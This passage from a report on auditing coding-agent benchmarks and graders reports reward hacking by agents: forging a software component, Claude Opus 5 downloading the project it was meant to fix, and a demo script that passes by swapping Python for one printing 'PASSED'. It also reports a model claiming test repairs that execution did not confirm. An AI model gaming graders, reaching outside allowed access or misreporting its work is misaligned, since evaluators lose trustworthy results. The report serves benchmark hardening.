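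None of the six is a badly chosen check like those in the `median` example. When the grader applies the reference patch itself, for example, even excellent tests would check the developers' solution instead of the agent's.

Du and colleagues removed some bad graders without reading them. They had a model attempt each task four times and kept only the tasks it solved one, two or three times. They did this to find tasks of suitable difficulty, but the rule also excludes graders that accept everything or reject everything. It can still keep a grader that the agent can fool only some of the time.

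Faults in the surrounding system were also the largest group in SWE-bench Pro, accounting for 247 of the 480 tasks that Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded. That count overstates the problem, because for 223 of those tasks the engineers changed only grading files, often just to stop a script from running unrelated tests. Other faults were more serious. For example, Python saves compiled copies of programs to avoid repeating work, and in some runs the grader loaded an old copy and tested the software as it was before the agent's changes.

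The original system also graded each patch in the same environment where the agent had worked. To demonstrate the risk, Dan and colleagues wrote a script that earned full marks by replacing the Python program with one that prints "PASSED", without changing the software it was supposed to patch. In other runs, agents that could not download a software component forged one. Dan and colleagues now copy each patch into a fresh environment before grading it, so changes outside the patch no longer count, but they still have to inspect the patch itself for forgeries.

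Blocking the network also matters. When network access was open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 runs, and in 25 of those it downloaded the project it was supposed to be fixing.

### What people, models and execution each catch

OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro gives the most direct comparison of human and model reviewers. An automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task, forming a view from the description, tests and reference patch before they saw any automated analysis.

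The agents and researcher judged 200 tasks broken, and the engineers judged 249 broken. They differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers named as the most common issue in 9.4 percent of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1 percent. People may be better at noticing what a test leaves out, but OpenAI had no independent answer key, so some of the engineers' extra reports may be false alarms. The comparison also can't show how many flaws the first filter missed.

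Models are useful for deciding where people should look, but their reports need checking. The engineers who worked on the repaired benchmark rejected the claims against 45 of the 200 suspect tasks, including 26 claims that the instructions revealed the solution.

Models are less reliable at repairing tests. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block known cheats, 65 of the 105 tests that gave a clear result (61.9 percent) failed on the reference patch. Such tests would penalize correct work in training. Typical faults included a wrong import and an assertion that contradicted the software's documented behavior.

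Asking another model to approve the tests did not solve this. Across four versions of the procedure, running the code could settle 61 of the model's claims that a test blocked a cheat, and only 31 of those claims were right. In the version without a check against the reference patch, the model reported that it had repaired seven of eight weak problems, but running the code confirmed one of those repairs.

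Running the code settles these questions with little effort. A new test should pass on the reference patch and fail on the cheat it is meant to block. A grader should accept the reference patch and reject an empty one. Dan and colleagues confirmed this for all 642 tasks.

Rajan ran a related check on 40 scientific tasks, deliberately corrupting correct results and submitting them to the graders. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full reward even when every location was missing. The earlier attacks had not broken any of these five.

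Execution still requires a standard of correctness, and the reference patch is an imperfect one. In 15 of the harmless cases in Rajan's training data, the agent's patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did, so a person has to decide what the task requires.

When Dan and colleagues repaired instructions, they had an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch write a solution from the new instructions. They accepted the repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This check catches missing requirements that a reader with the reference patch would fill in without noticing, but it doesn't test whether a wrong solution would also pass.

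The code that performs these checks can contain errors too. Rajan found that one script had loaded the wrong list of cheats, so 19 of the 20 patches it tried to block were not the ones he had verified. Another script applied the parts of a patch that fitted, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither produced an error message. Rajan now has the second script stop whenever it can't apply a patch in full.
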